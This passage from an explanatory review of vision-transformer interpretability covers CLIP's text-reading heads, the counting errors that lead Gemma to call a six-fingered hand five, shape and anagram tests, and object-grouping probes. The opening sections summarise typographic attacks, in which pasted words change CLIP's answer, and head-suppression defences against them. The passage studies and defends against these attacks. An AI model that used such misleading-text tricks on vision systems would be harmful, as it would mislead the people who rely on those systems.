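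Hufe and colleagues also varied how much attention the CLS token gives to itself in these heads. They set its share to different values and rescaled the attention to patches to fill the rest. The larger the CLS token's share, the less the pasted word influenced the answer. This makes it unlikely that switching the heads off helped only by disrupting the model.

These late heads may be compatible with the finding that early intervention suffices, because the two studies intervene in different places. Żukowska and colleagues change the outputs at all tokens, including the patches where the letters are, while Hufe and colleagues change only what reaches the CLS token. Plausibly, early layers process the letters within and between nearby patches, and later heads copy the result to the CLS token, so damage to either step would weaken the attack. Nobody has yet tested this link by suppressing the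 early connections and checking whether the eight heads lose their signal.

Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may not work for systems that pass patch tokens to a language model, because the patches still contain the text.

### Finding text heads without labels

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied what information the attention heads carry as well as where they attend. They trained a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head, so every feature belongs to one head.

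They then collected the images that activate each feature and measured how similar these images are in CLIP's own space. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike. One text feature was active on images with the words "Tamron" and "Tabor", which had little else in common. A head with many features of this sort is probably a text head. Another score uses gradients to estimate how much the patches with text support each feature:

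text score = T / (T + R)

where T is the average support from patches with text and R is the average support from the other patches. A feature with T = 0.3 and R = 0.1 scores 0.75.

Liu and colleagues shifted the attention of the highest-scoring heads from the patches to the CLS token. This improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of typographic attacks, and reduced accuracy on general image recognition by no more than about 1%. Many heads scored between the extremes and the team left them unclassified, so the division between text heads and object heads is clear only among the highest- and lowest-scoring heads.

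A second version acts only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. It keeps most of the protection and barely hurts performance on ordinary photographs. The test considers only how strong the output is, so it could suppress a useful shop sign as readily as a misleading word.

### When the word and the object agree

An attack shows that text conflicting with the object can change CLIP's answer. We can't infer from this that the model uses the word "bakery" to recognise a bakery. The shape of the building may be enough, or the text may add support that the model doesn't need.

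Lin and colleagues directly measured the effect of printed text that agrees with a caption, rather than with an object's name. When they used image-editing software to remove printed words that also appeared in the caption, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Removing randomly placed areas in the same way lowered it only to 0.334, so nearly all of the fall came from losing the words rather than from the editing. *T-MARS* (2023) found a similar contrast. Masking text greatly reduced the match between image and caption when the image's only useful content was text, and hardly changed it when the image had only visual content.

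These results show that CLIP uses text in a picture that matches the caption, but they probably overstate how important such text is for recognising objects. Many of the pictures are book covers, posters and advertisements, whose captions may repeat a title or a brand. LAION also includes only pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.28, which favours pictures whose text matches the caption.

When Hufe and colleagues blurred all detected text in ordinary photographs, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points in any of the five models. This seems to suggest the opposite, but many of these photographs presumably contain no text, and some contain watermarks or other words that don't help.

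Accuracy can also stay the same when the class score falls, as may have happened when DINO lost its ten leading features. Suppose a bottle's shape puts "wine bottle" 3 points ahead of the next class, and the word on its label adds 2 more. Blurring the label reduces the lead from 5 to 3, but the model still answers "wine bottle". Lin and colleagues measured a similarity score, which can fall without changing the predicted class, so the two findings are compatible.

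Colour provides a more controlled comparison. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "RED" and have to name the colour of its ink. CLIP chose among sentences that each gave a different ink colour:

| Printed letters | Correct ink colour |
|---|---|
| Word that matches the ink | About 100% |
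| Scrambled letters | About 78% |
| Word for another colour | About 20% |

Compared with scrambled letters, a conflicting word lowers accuracy by nearly 60 points and a matching word raises it by about 20. The gain is less certain because only ten pictures had matching words. CLIP may also get those pictures right without using the ink colour, since the printed word gives the same answer. Teker and colleagues found that words produced larger and more separable differences in CLIP's image vectors than ink colours did, which may be why CLIP usually goes by the word when the two conflict.

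The preference for text extends to many systems that answer questions about images. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 47 of them on pictures of objects with printed words. They were less accurate when the word didn't match the object, and 35 were clearly better at naming the word than the object. The difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched pictures doesn't show how much matching words help and how much mismatched words hurt.

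Some evidence suggests that text that matches the object takes the same route as misleading text. Hufe and colleagues found that the head with the highest text share in ViT-B also attends more to patches containing watermarks or copyright notices in ordinary photographs, so it evidently responds to text even when nobody added it to mislead the model. However, none of these studies has switched off the text heads and measured the effect on photographs where the words help.

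To test whether the eight heads also carry text that helps recognition, an experimenter could photograph the same wine bottle with a blank label, scrambled letters, the word "wine" and the word "milk", and measure the "wine bottle" score with the heads on and off. If they do carry such text, "wine" should raise the score only while they are on. Repeating the test with a carton would show whether the word adds the same amount to any shape or its effect depends on the object it is printed on.

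## A hand with six fingers: when a familiar shape overrides a count

A familiar shape can make a model give the wrong number, much as a pasted word can make CLIP give the wrong name for an object. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, researchers gave Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, a picture of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model answered "5", and the researchers traced the features that led to this answer.

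### Digits, quantities and number concepts

"Number feature" can mean three things. A digit feature responds to a printed shape such as 6, as the numeral feature in CLIP's wall clock circuit does. A quantity feature responds to how many objects are visible, such as six apples. A number concept represents six in any form, so it can be active for the digit, the apples or the word "six".

A bus with "6" painted on its door and four visible wheels shows both a digit and a quantity. A six-fingered hand shows a quantity but no digit, so to answer correctly, Gemma has to turn the number of fingers into the concept of six and then into the output "6".

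### Tracing Gemma's answer

Gemma's image encoder is a ViT from the SigLIP family. It cuts an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, and the model then pools their tokens into 256 image tokens, each covering about 56 × 56 pixels. A 34-layer language model receives these tokens together with the text prompt.

The team trained one transcoder for each MLP block of the language model, with 48 features active at a time. The school bus study put its transcoders inside the image encoder, but this team put none in its encoder, SigLIP. The traced circuit therefore starts after SigLIP has finished, and the image tokens already contain any mistake SigLIP made.

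The attribution graph connects image tokens, prompt words, active features and possible answers. As in the school bus diagram, a feature's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by how much each unit of activation adds to the later feature. Here the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input, because the method freezes the attention weights and other nonlinear steps at their values for this picture.

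Like the wall clock's circuit, the graph therefore leaves out any effect a feature has on where later heads attend. If recognising a hand made a head attend less to the individual fingers, the graph wouldn't show that effect.

People then turned the graph into a circuit by examining the texts and images that activate each feature, grouping features that seemed to do the same job, and adding up the connections between groups. To label features active on image tokens, they also used maps of where SigLIP attends, though the team says these maps sometimes miss the relevant part of the picture.

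### From "hand" to "five"

The resulting circuit is short. The image tokens activate a visual feature that represents both a hand and the number five. This feature activates features for the number 5, which raise the score of "5". Some features for the number 2 are also active in the upper layers, perhaps because hands come in pairs.

The team found no feature in the graph for the number six or for six objects. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

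This low score means the hand feature probably didn't just outweigh a correct count at the output. If a count of six added 3 to the score of "6" and the hand feature added 5 to the score of "5", the model would still answer "5", but "6" would be 3 points ahead of "7". Gemma's scores show no such lead, so the model probably either never formed the count or lost it before the output.

The study's main text says that features for 6 were suppressed. The graph doesn't show this, because a missing feature may never have been active. A transcoder could also fail to learn a separate feature for six objects, in which case the information might be in an error node.

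### Pictured sums and groups of three

The same study traced how Gemma answered a picture of an unfinished sum, such as 1 + 2. In the lower layers, the image tokens activated a feature for numerals from 0 to 5. Other features were active on groups of three objects, or on charts with attention near the 3 on an axis. Features for mathematical operations appeared in the middle and upper layers, and the team suggests these carry out the addition.

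The team also found visual features for the answer, 3, in the intermediate layers, and concluded that the model may do part of the sum with visual features. This is hard to establish from one graph, and they acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish features that help with a calculation from features that represent its result. "1 + 2" also consists of three printed symbols, which might activate a feature for groups of three. A picture of "1 + 4" would help test this, because it also has three symbols but a different answer.

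The group-of-three features are the study's main evidence that Gemma can represent quantities correctly. Because the finger graph contained no similar features for six, the team suspects a fault in the image encoder. However, a model that can represent three objects may not be able to represent six, even with a perfect encoder.

### Where pictures and meanings merge

In Gemma's language model, features that combine what something looks like with what its name means appeared only from around layer 20. A picture of Mars, for example, first activates visual features for planets and later a feature for both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars". The 0-to-5 feature is a partial exception, which the team takes as a sign that pictures and meanings can merge earlier for simple things like numerals.

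Some features in the upper layers still respond to how things look. A picture of a sea otter strongly activated a feature for sea lions, and the team thinks this is because the animals look alike. The hand-and-five feature is also visual, so the wrong count doesn't seem to depend on the model first arriving at the word "hand".

All of this comes from expert labels on one model's features, but the team also tested a causal link in the Mars circuit. Using the prompt "This is the planet", they suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on Earth features from another circuit. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This test used a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, and the team judged the changes qualitatively.

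The study reports no such intervention for the finger or addition circuits, so the link from "hand" to "five" and the merging around layer 20 are hypotheses that experts drew from the graph.

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) tested new transcoders on the same model by removing image patches. Removing the ten patches that the transcoders ranked as most important to a word in a caption lowered that word's probability more than removing patches chosen with SAEs. When a question had nothing to do with the picture, such as one about the capital of France, removing the top patches had almost no effect. These results make transcoder graphs more credible as a guide to which parts of an image matter, but they don't test the finger circuit.

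### How often models give the usual count

Many other models make the same kind of mistake. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on *CounterCount*, a set of 554 pairs of images. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of parts and the other shows an altered number, such as a hand with seven fingers. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count.

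Models make this error on real medical images as well as edited ones. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on real medical images. When a patient had extra fingers or toes, the models answered five in 74% of cases. Larger models and longer reasoning helped little with unusual anatomy in general. Errors can be even more frequent for animals. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports 2.12% accuracy on pictures of birds and mammals with one extra leg, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the usual number.

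Gemma-3-4B is rather poorly suited to studying this bias in isolation. In Mayer and colleagues' test, it was right on only 43.9% of images of typical anatomy and 37.0% of images of unusual anatomy, so some of its wrong counts may come from poor vision in general.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which fits the finding that a visual hand feature leads to "five". Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, so recognising the whole object seems to cause at least some of the errors.

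Accuracy also depends on where the model attends. When Gemma-3-4B answered correctly, its last token gave 19.6% more attention to the altered parts than when it answered wrongly. Increasing attention to these parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models, but this estimate is optimistic because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model. The gain shows that the image tokens sometimes contain evidence the model doesn't use. It also shows a limitation of the finger graph, which freezes attention and so can't explain why the model attends too little to the fingers.

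### Do image encoders represent quantity?

If SigLIP never represents the sixth finger, no change to the language model can reliably recover it. Several studies have tested whether image encoders represent quantity, mainly using pictures of separate objects.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, showed networks pictures of up to 30 black and white dots. A linear classifier used the activations of a trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to judge which of two pictures had more dots, and it was right 85.4% of the time. With an untrained AlexNet it was still right 84.5% of the time, so some information about quantity is evidently available before a network has learned anything.

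Training made more difference when two cues conflicted. When the picture with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer white dots in total, the classifier identified it correctly 49.9% of the time with the untrained network and 60.6% with the trained one. In all 12 types of network tested, including ViT-B/16, training on ordinary photographs moved the directions for total number and proportion closer to a right angle. A DINO version of ViT-B/16, trained without labels, showed the same change.

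Cho and colleagues then edited the activations to change this angle. When the angle was larger, removing the directions for one property damaged the other less, but accuracy hardly changed. So a classifier can read a quantity accurately even if the network hasn't separated it well from other properties.

*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that linear classifiers could also recover the number of dots from early layers of the image encoders in vision-language models. Strong and weak models differed mainly in the later layers of their language models. One of the models used a SigLIP encoder, so it is less likely that SigLIP is generally unable to represent quantity. But these classifiers show only that the information is present.

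Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, added an intervention. They trained a small model to count black stones on Go boards, with each stone the size of one patch. A classifier decided whether each image token contained a black stone, and the researchers added up its answers:

count = Σ_i classifier(token i)

Masking one to five of the tokens that contained stones lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked. This shows that these tokens affect the count, at least for boards within the model's training range.

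The model had learned to count up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text, so it already had the number words up to 99. On boards with 50 or more stones its accuracy fell to zero, although the classifier's total remained correct up to 120. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model failed to connect the visual quantity to a number word.

An accurate total doesn't show that the encoder represents "75", because the classifier finds individual stones and the researchers add them up. However, the small model did have some usable information about quantity beyond individual stones. It could often judge whether a board with more than 49 stones matched a list of the same length, with over 70% accuracy for much of the range up to 99.

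### From image tokens to a number word

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) warn in *Counting Circuits* that linear classifiers can exceed 99% accuracy on simple artificial images even before a vision-language model has processed them. They instead used activation patching to trace how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts. The model answered correctly on 76% of their black-dot pictures.

Researchers paired images that showed different numbers of objects, such as three dots and five dots, in layouts as similar as possible. Before layer 15 of the language model, replacing one image's tokens with those from the other usually changed the answer to the other count. From layer 15 to 22, replacing the last token of the prompt had this effect instead, and from layer 23 number words became prominent in the model's predictions. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports a similar two-stage pattern in the same model.

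This is stronger evidence than the finger graph because it changes the model's own activations and measures the answer. It is also consistent with the late merging in Gemma, although layer numbers in different models aren't directly comparable. In Qwen, information about quantity evidently appears first in the image tokens and later reaches the place where the model produces a number word.

A model can represent the correct count and still give the wrong answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers could often recover the true count from a language model's activations even when its answer was wrong. Shifting the activations from the direction for the wrong count towards the direction for the right one improved accuracy, while random changes reduced it. The improvement shows that the direction affects the answer, but because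 the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction, it doesn't show that the model had the correct count for every picture it got wrong.

### Where is the sixth finger lost?

Separate dots are easier to represent than fingers, which join at the palm and may share an image token with a neighbour. Gemma's pooling step could also blur two fingers together after SigLIP has distinguished them. Evidence that encoders can represent dots therefore doesn't rule out Gemma's encoder as the source of the error.

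To narrow down the cause, researchers could take pictures of the same hands with five and six fingers and train a classifier to tell them apart, first using SigLIP's tokens before pooling and then after. The classifier would have to work on new hands, and an untrained encoder would serve as a control. If it worked only before pooling, then pooling probably loses information about the number of fingers.

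They could also switch off the hand-and-five feature in Gemma's language model. If "6" then rose above "7" and "1", evidence for the sixth finger must have reached the language model, where the feature had been suppressing it. If "6" stayed level with them, they could keep the feature off and also increase attention to the fingers. If "6" rose only after this second change, that would suggest the problem lay in the attention weights that the original graph held fixed.

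## Rearranged parts: how much recognition depends on overall shape

Gemma seems to have answered "5" because it recognised a hand, but a model doesn't necessarily need a hand's overall shape to recognise it. A few knuckles and fingernails might be enough, wherever they are in the picture. Murphy's ViT without attention showed that separate patches are often enough to classify an ordinary photograph, so accuracy on such photographs is weak evidence that a model uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

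Murphy also trained models with a loss that penalised each head for the information it passed between patches, so that only the most useful information was still passed. Under a very high penalty, only one head stayed active, and it marked patches whose content recurred elsewhere in the image. Pasting 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into an image moved the head's output for that patch further each time. All three training runs produced such a head. In this small model, the most useful information to pass between patches was apparently about repetition, which is closer to texture than to shape.

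### Sixteen pieces, two animals

A better test needs pictures in which only the arrangement of the parts identifies the object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images in which both images contain the same 16 square pieces in different orders. One pair shows a wolf and an elephant.

They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once for each animal:

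noise = ε(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹ ε(Πz, elephant)

Here z is the unfinished picture, ε is the model's estimate, Π rearranges the pieces and Π⁻¹ puts them back. Each step therefore makes the picture look more like a wolf when the pieces are in one order and more like an elephant when they are in the other.

The finished set has 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. The prompts asked for black paint on a grey background, so colour gives little help. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a model names both pictures correctly:

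score = (pairs with both pictures right) / (all pairs)

A model that used only the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures. It could be right on half of the pictures and still score zero. Guessing among nine animals would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
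| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images only | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | – | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 61.3% | 5.5% |

The best models came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. SigLIP and the supervised ViT have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP got 56 pairs right and the supervised ViT only 17. Their training must explain most of the gap, but we can't tell whether it was the method or the images, because the two models differ in both.

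Some of the gap may also reflect how well a model handles unusual pictures in general, rather than how much it uses shape. A model that is bad at recognising paintings will get a low score even if it uses arrangement well. Models with high scores also did better on noisy photographs (a correlation of 0.81).

BagNets are convolutional networks that classify an image from small regions, at most 33 pixels wide. They can therefore test whether a model could score well using only the new local patterns that appear where two pieces meet, such as an eye made from two halves. The three versions scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, which suggests that these patterns are not enough. But a model could still recognise a trunk that spans two or three pieces, each about 60 pixels wide, and ignore the rest of the elephant. A high score therefore shows that a model uses arrangement over more than a tiny region,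 but not that it uses the whole outline.

### The older question of shape against texture

Researchers used to test reliance on shape with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People choose the shape about 95% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70 to 80% of trials. But a model can score higher on this test just by getting worse at recognising texture.

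Doshi and colleagues found that three known ways of making models prefer shape, including training on pictures with altered textures, raised that preference a lot but raised the anagram score little or not at all. Across all 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so one accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

In an earlier study, *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), Ge, Xiao and colleagues tested colour as well as shape and texture. They trained a separate convolutional network on each cue and combined the outputs with a small fourth network. On classes the researchers expected to differ mainly in shape, the shape network was 90% accurate, the texture network 84% and the colour network 71%. On classes chosen for their colours, the colour network was the most accurate at 82%, and the shape network reached 70%.

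The choice of classes largely determined which cue was most useful, so there is little point in looking for one fixed set of weights for shape, texture and colour. The experiment also shows how useful each cue can be to a network given only that cue, which may differ from how much a ViT relies on it when all three are available.

### How far attention has to reach

In a ViT, information about arrangement has to pass between patches through attention, so Doshi and colleagues restricted attention by distance in DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which divides the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one attention block at a time, they let each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches further away. The CLS token could still attend to everything.

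Letting patches exchange information only with their neighbours greatly lowered the shape score and changed the final CLS vector. The damage was greatest in the middle layers and smaller in the early and late ones, which gives a U-shaped curve when plotted against depth. Letting patches exchange information only with distant ones had little or no effect. Since the CLS token could still collect information from every patch, the damage must come from the lost exchange between patches. DINOv2 evidently does more than collect a list of parts in the CLS token. The wall clock's circuit couldn't have shown this exchange because it averages over patches.

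The "neighbours only" rule blocks far more patches than the "distant only" rule, though. A patch and those within two steps of it total 13, so "neighbours only" blocks at least 243 of the 256 patches, while "distant only" blocks at most 13. Some of the damage could come from the number of patches blocked rather than their distance. A fairer comparison would leave each patch with 13 randomly chosen distant ones.

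The same restriction harmed the supervised ViT-B/16 less. Its shape score had less room to fall, but its CLS vector also changed less, which suggests that the model relies less on distant patches.

A second analysis compared the vectors that models produce for different pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large relative of CLIP with a shape score of 77.8%, two pictures made from the same pieces had similar vectors even if they showed different animals. Just after the midpoint, pictures of the same animal began to have noticeably similar vectors, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer affected the similarity. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected the similarity more than the animal did, even in the last layers.

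### Telling an object from its background

A model can only use an object's outline if it can tell which side of an edge belongs to the object. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* tested for this information in 25 ViTs with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations. For each layer, the team of *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained a probe to calculate

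p(object) = σ(w · f + b)

where f is a patch token, w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. The training photographs each showed one dominant object, and the team left out patches that contained both object and background.

The team then tested the same probes, without further training, on other images. Some kept the outlines from the photographs but had random textures or colours. Others were artificial shapes that isolated one cue at a time. These are the accuracies of the weakest and strongest models:

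| Test images | Probe trained on photographs | Probe trained on similar test images | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2% | – | 92.4% |
| Random textures | 85.8–98.6% | 96.4–99.7% | 94.4% |
| Enclosed shape | 78.7–98.6% | 96.7–99.9% | 72.1% |
| Convex side of a curve | 55.5–73.0% | 87.9–97.7% | 55.0% |
| Stripes with parallel edges | 49.8–65.2% | 78.4–91.8% | 62.7% |
| Symmetrical columns | 50.1–56.7% | 60.7–81.8% | 52.3% |

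The simple rules pick out the object by its size or position. One of them reached 94.4% on the images with random textures, so a probe's success on those images isn't very impressive by itself. The enclosed shapes are a better test, because the simple rules do badly on them and the strongest models are still almost perfect. Most models trained to name objects from labels lost more accuracy than the others when the textures changed.

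The probes did much worse on curves, stripes and columns. Probes trained directly on such images did far better, so the information was present. The direction that separates object from background in photographs is probably only weakly related to convexity, parallel edges or symmetry, since photographs offer easier cues, such as a background that surrounds the object on all sides. The artificial images also have no true answer. A curve divides the image in two, and the team counts the convex side as the object because people tend to see it that way. An accuracy near 50% therefore means the model lacks this preference, not that it made a mistake.

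In most models, the information was clearest in the middle layers. Probes on early layers did fairly well on photographs but were near chance on the artificial images, so these probes had probably picked up patterns that merely tend to appear alongside objects.

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it. The weights w belong to the probe, and the network may have no later component that uses the same direction. The team therefore draws no conclusions about how the information affects what a model can do.

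### An early head that fills in a notch

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) intervened on BEiT, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches. They showed it 10,000 black darts (triangles with a notch in one side) with the notch hidden, and let it complete the picture. BEiT usually filled in the notch, turning the dart into a convex triangle.

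Added up, the direct contributions to this choice did not clearly favour any option until the last layers. But head 9 in the first layer (layer 0) pushed slightly towards the triangle. When Arnold and Gröbner reduced that head's output to 30% of normal, the model tended to keep the notch.

So a single early head can change how a ViT completes a shape, but it is less clear that the head represents convexity. Black surrounds much of the notch, so the head might just copy "black" from nearby patches into the hidden ones. Hiding a gap between two separate black shapes would help to test this, because filling it in wouldn't make either shape convex. The experiment also concerns how the model fills in patches, and weakening the same head might not affect how it names objects.

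### Which patches belong together?

An image often contains several objects, so a model may also need to represent which patches belong to the same one. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* tested for this with a probe that takes two patch tokens, x and y:

p(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The probe multiplies the two tokens together, and it worked better than a probe that only adds evidence from each token separately. Attention similarly multiplies a query by a key, so it could in principle use the same signal.

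In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a task from psychology. They placed two dots on a photograph and asked whether both were on the same object. People were right 90% of the time. To test the models, they used a small network to answer from the last-layer tokens for the two patches under the dots.

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) removed the differences in colour and texture that help tell objects apart in photographs by using images of two identical blobs close together. A probe classified whether two patches came from the same blob.

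The three tests give quite different pictures of some models:

| Training | Patches in photographs (ViT-L) | Two dots (ViT-B) | Identical blobs (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 98.7% |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 72.2% | 95.5% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | – | 91.3% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy without the model | 72.6% | 50% | 50.1% |

On patches in photographs, MAE barely beats the 72.6% baseline from always answering "different", but it does best of all on blobs. It may be good at following outlines but bad at grouping the varied surfaces of a real object. The supervised model's result on the dots may be low because Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer. In the first test, its signal was strongest about 40% of the way through the network.

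To describe how this signal fades with distance, Singal fitted a curve to the probability that a probe links two patches of one object:

P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches. For DINOv3 on one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. The floor c was about 0.43. This floor seems to reflect what kind of object the patches show. The probe confused two objects of the same class more often than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 points, about twice the gap for a simple comparison of how similar the tokens were. It also grouped parts with their wholes, such as a handle with its mug.

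### Following a contour across patches

Tartaglini and Lepori also asked how a ViT could identify two patches as part of the same blob. A continuous edge is a good clue, so they scrambled each blob by rotating or rearranging its patches. The probes' accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, but stayed above 80%. Continuity therefore helps, but the probes also use other clues. Some of the drop may also be because the probes were trained only on intact blobs.

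To find the heads responsible, they took one patch on the edge of a blob and slid it in and out of line with its neighbours. They then compared the attention it received with the attention to a rotated copy:

continuity score = (attention when the edge lines up) / (attention when the patch is rotated)

A score of 8 means that a head gives eight times as much attention to a patch that continues the edge as to one that doesn't. Most high-scoring heads were in the first four layers, and largely the same heads scored highly on blobs, open curves and real objects. These heads could plausibly help a ViT join the short lines and curves that its early features detect in separate patches.

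Tartaglini and Lepori then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads before each probed layer with their means. In every model, this harmed the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones for at least one layer. Replacing these heads usually had a more selective effect than removing random heads from the same layers. But the main comparison uses the layer with the most selective effect in each model, which makes the result look stronger than it would on average. They call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

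### Shuffling the same-object signal

The team behind *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* intervened on the signal itself. In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they used the probe to separate out the part of each token that seemed to carry it. They then shuffled these parts among the patches, or moved them towards the average for the true object. New classifiers, trained on the altered tokens, had to outline objects in the image. The first two scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones:

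| Change to the signal | Regions by class | Individual objects | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Replaced with the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Shuffling reduced the score for individual objects by a fifth and the score for classes by about a ninth. Moving the signal halfway to the true object average improved both scores slightly, while replacing it completely improved only the score for individual objects. We would expect these larger effects on individual objects if the signal mainly helps to tell one object from another. DINO's training loss also rose, which suggests that the model's own output depends on whatever the shuffling disturbed.

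The weak point is that the part the probe picks out may also carry colour or texture, so shuffling it could do harm for other reasons. Shuffling a random part of the same size would show how much of the harm has other causes. The team says it hasn't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### From grouped patches to a name

Naming a bus requires information about what kind of object it is, but not about which of two buses a patch belongs to. DINOv2-Large seems to lose the second kind of information in its later layers. In a test picture with identical red cars, the middle layers kept the cars apart, but later layers increasingly treated them as one object. Patch positions also became harder to recover around layer 21 of 24. The researchers suggest that the network uses position to separate objects and discards it once it is no longer useful.

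This fits the anagram results, where information from distant patches matters most in the middle layers and the kind of animal dominates the later ones. But these findings don't establish that a ViT groups patches into an object, works out its shape and then names it. Most of the evidence for grouping comes from probes, and the interventions measured probe accuracy, outlines or training loss. Only the limits on attention changed how often a model named the animal correctly.

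Grouping patches into objects and using their arrangement also appear to be partly separate. The supervised ViT-L identified patches of the same object slightly better than CLIP did, but the smaller supervised ViT did far worse on anagrams than the related SigLIP. DINOv2 needs attention between distant patches to solve anagrams, even though the same-object signal is weakest over long distances. A model may pass information about parts and positions between patches without first identifying them as one object.

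Repeating the shuffling experiment on anagrams would test whether DINOv2 relies on grouping to name the animal. If shuffling the same-object signal lowered the model's shape score much more than shuffling a random part of the same size, the model would need something in that signal to recognise the animal. Accuracy on ordinary photographs might hardly change, because the pieces alone are often enough to recognise the object. Removing the early contour heads and measuring the shape score would show whether naming the animal depends on joining edges across patches.
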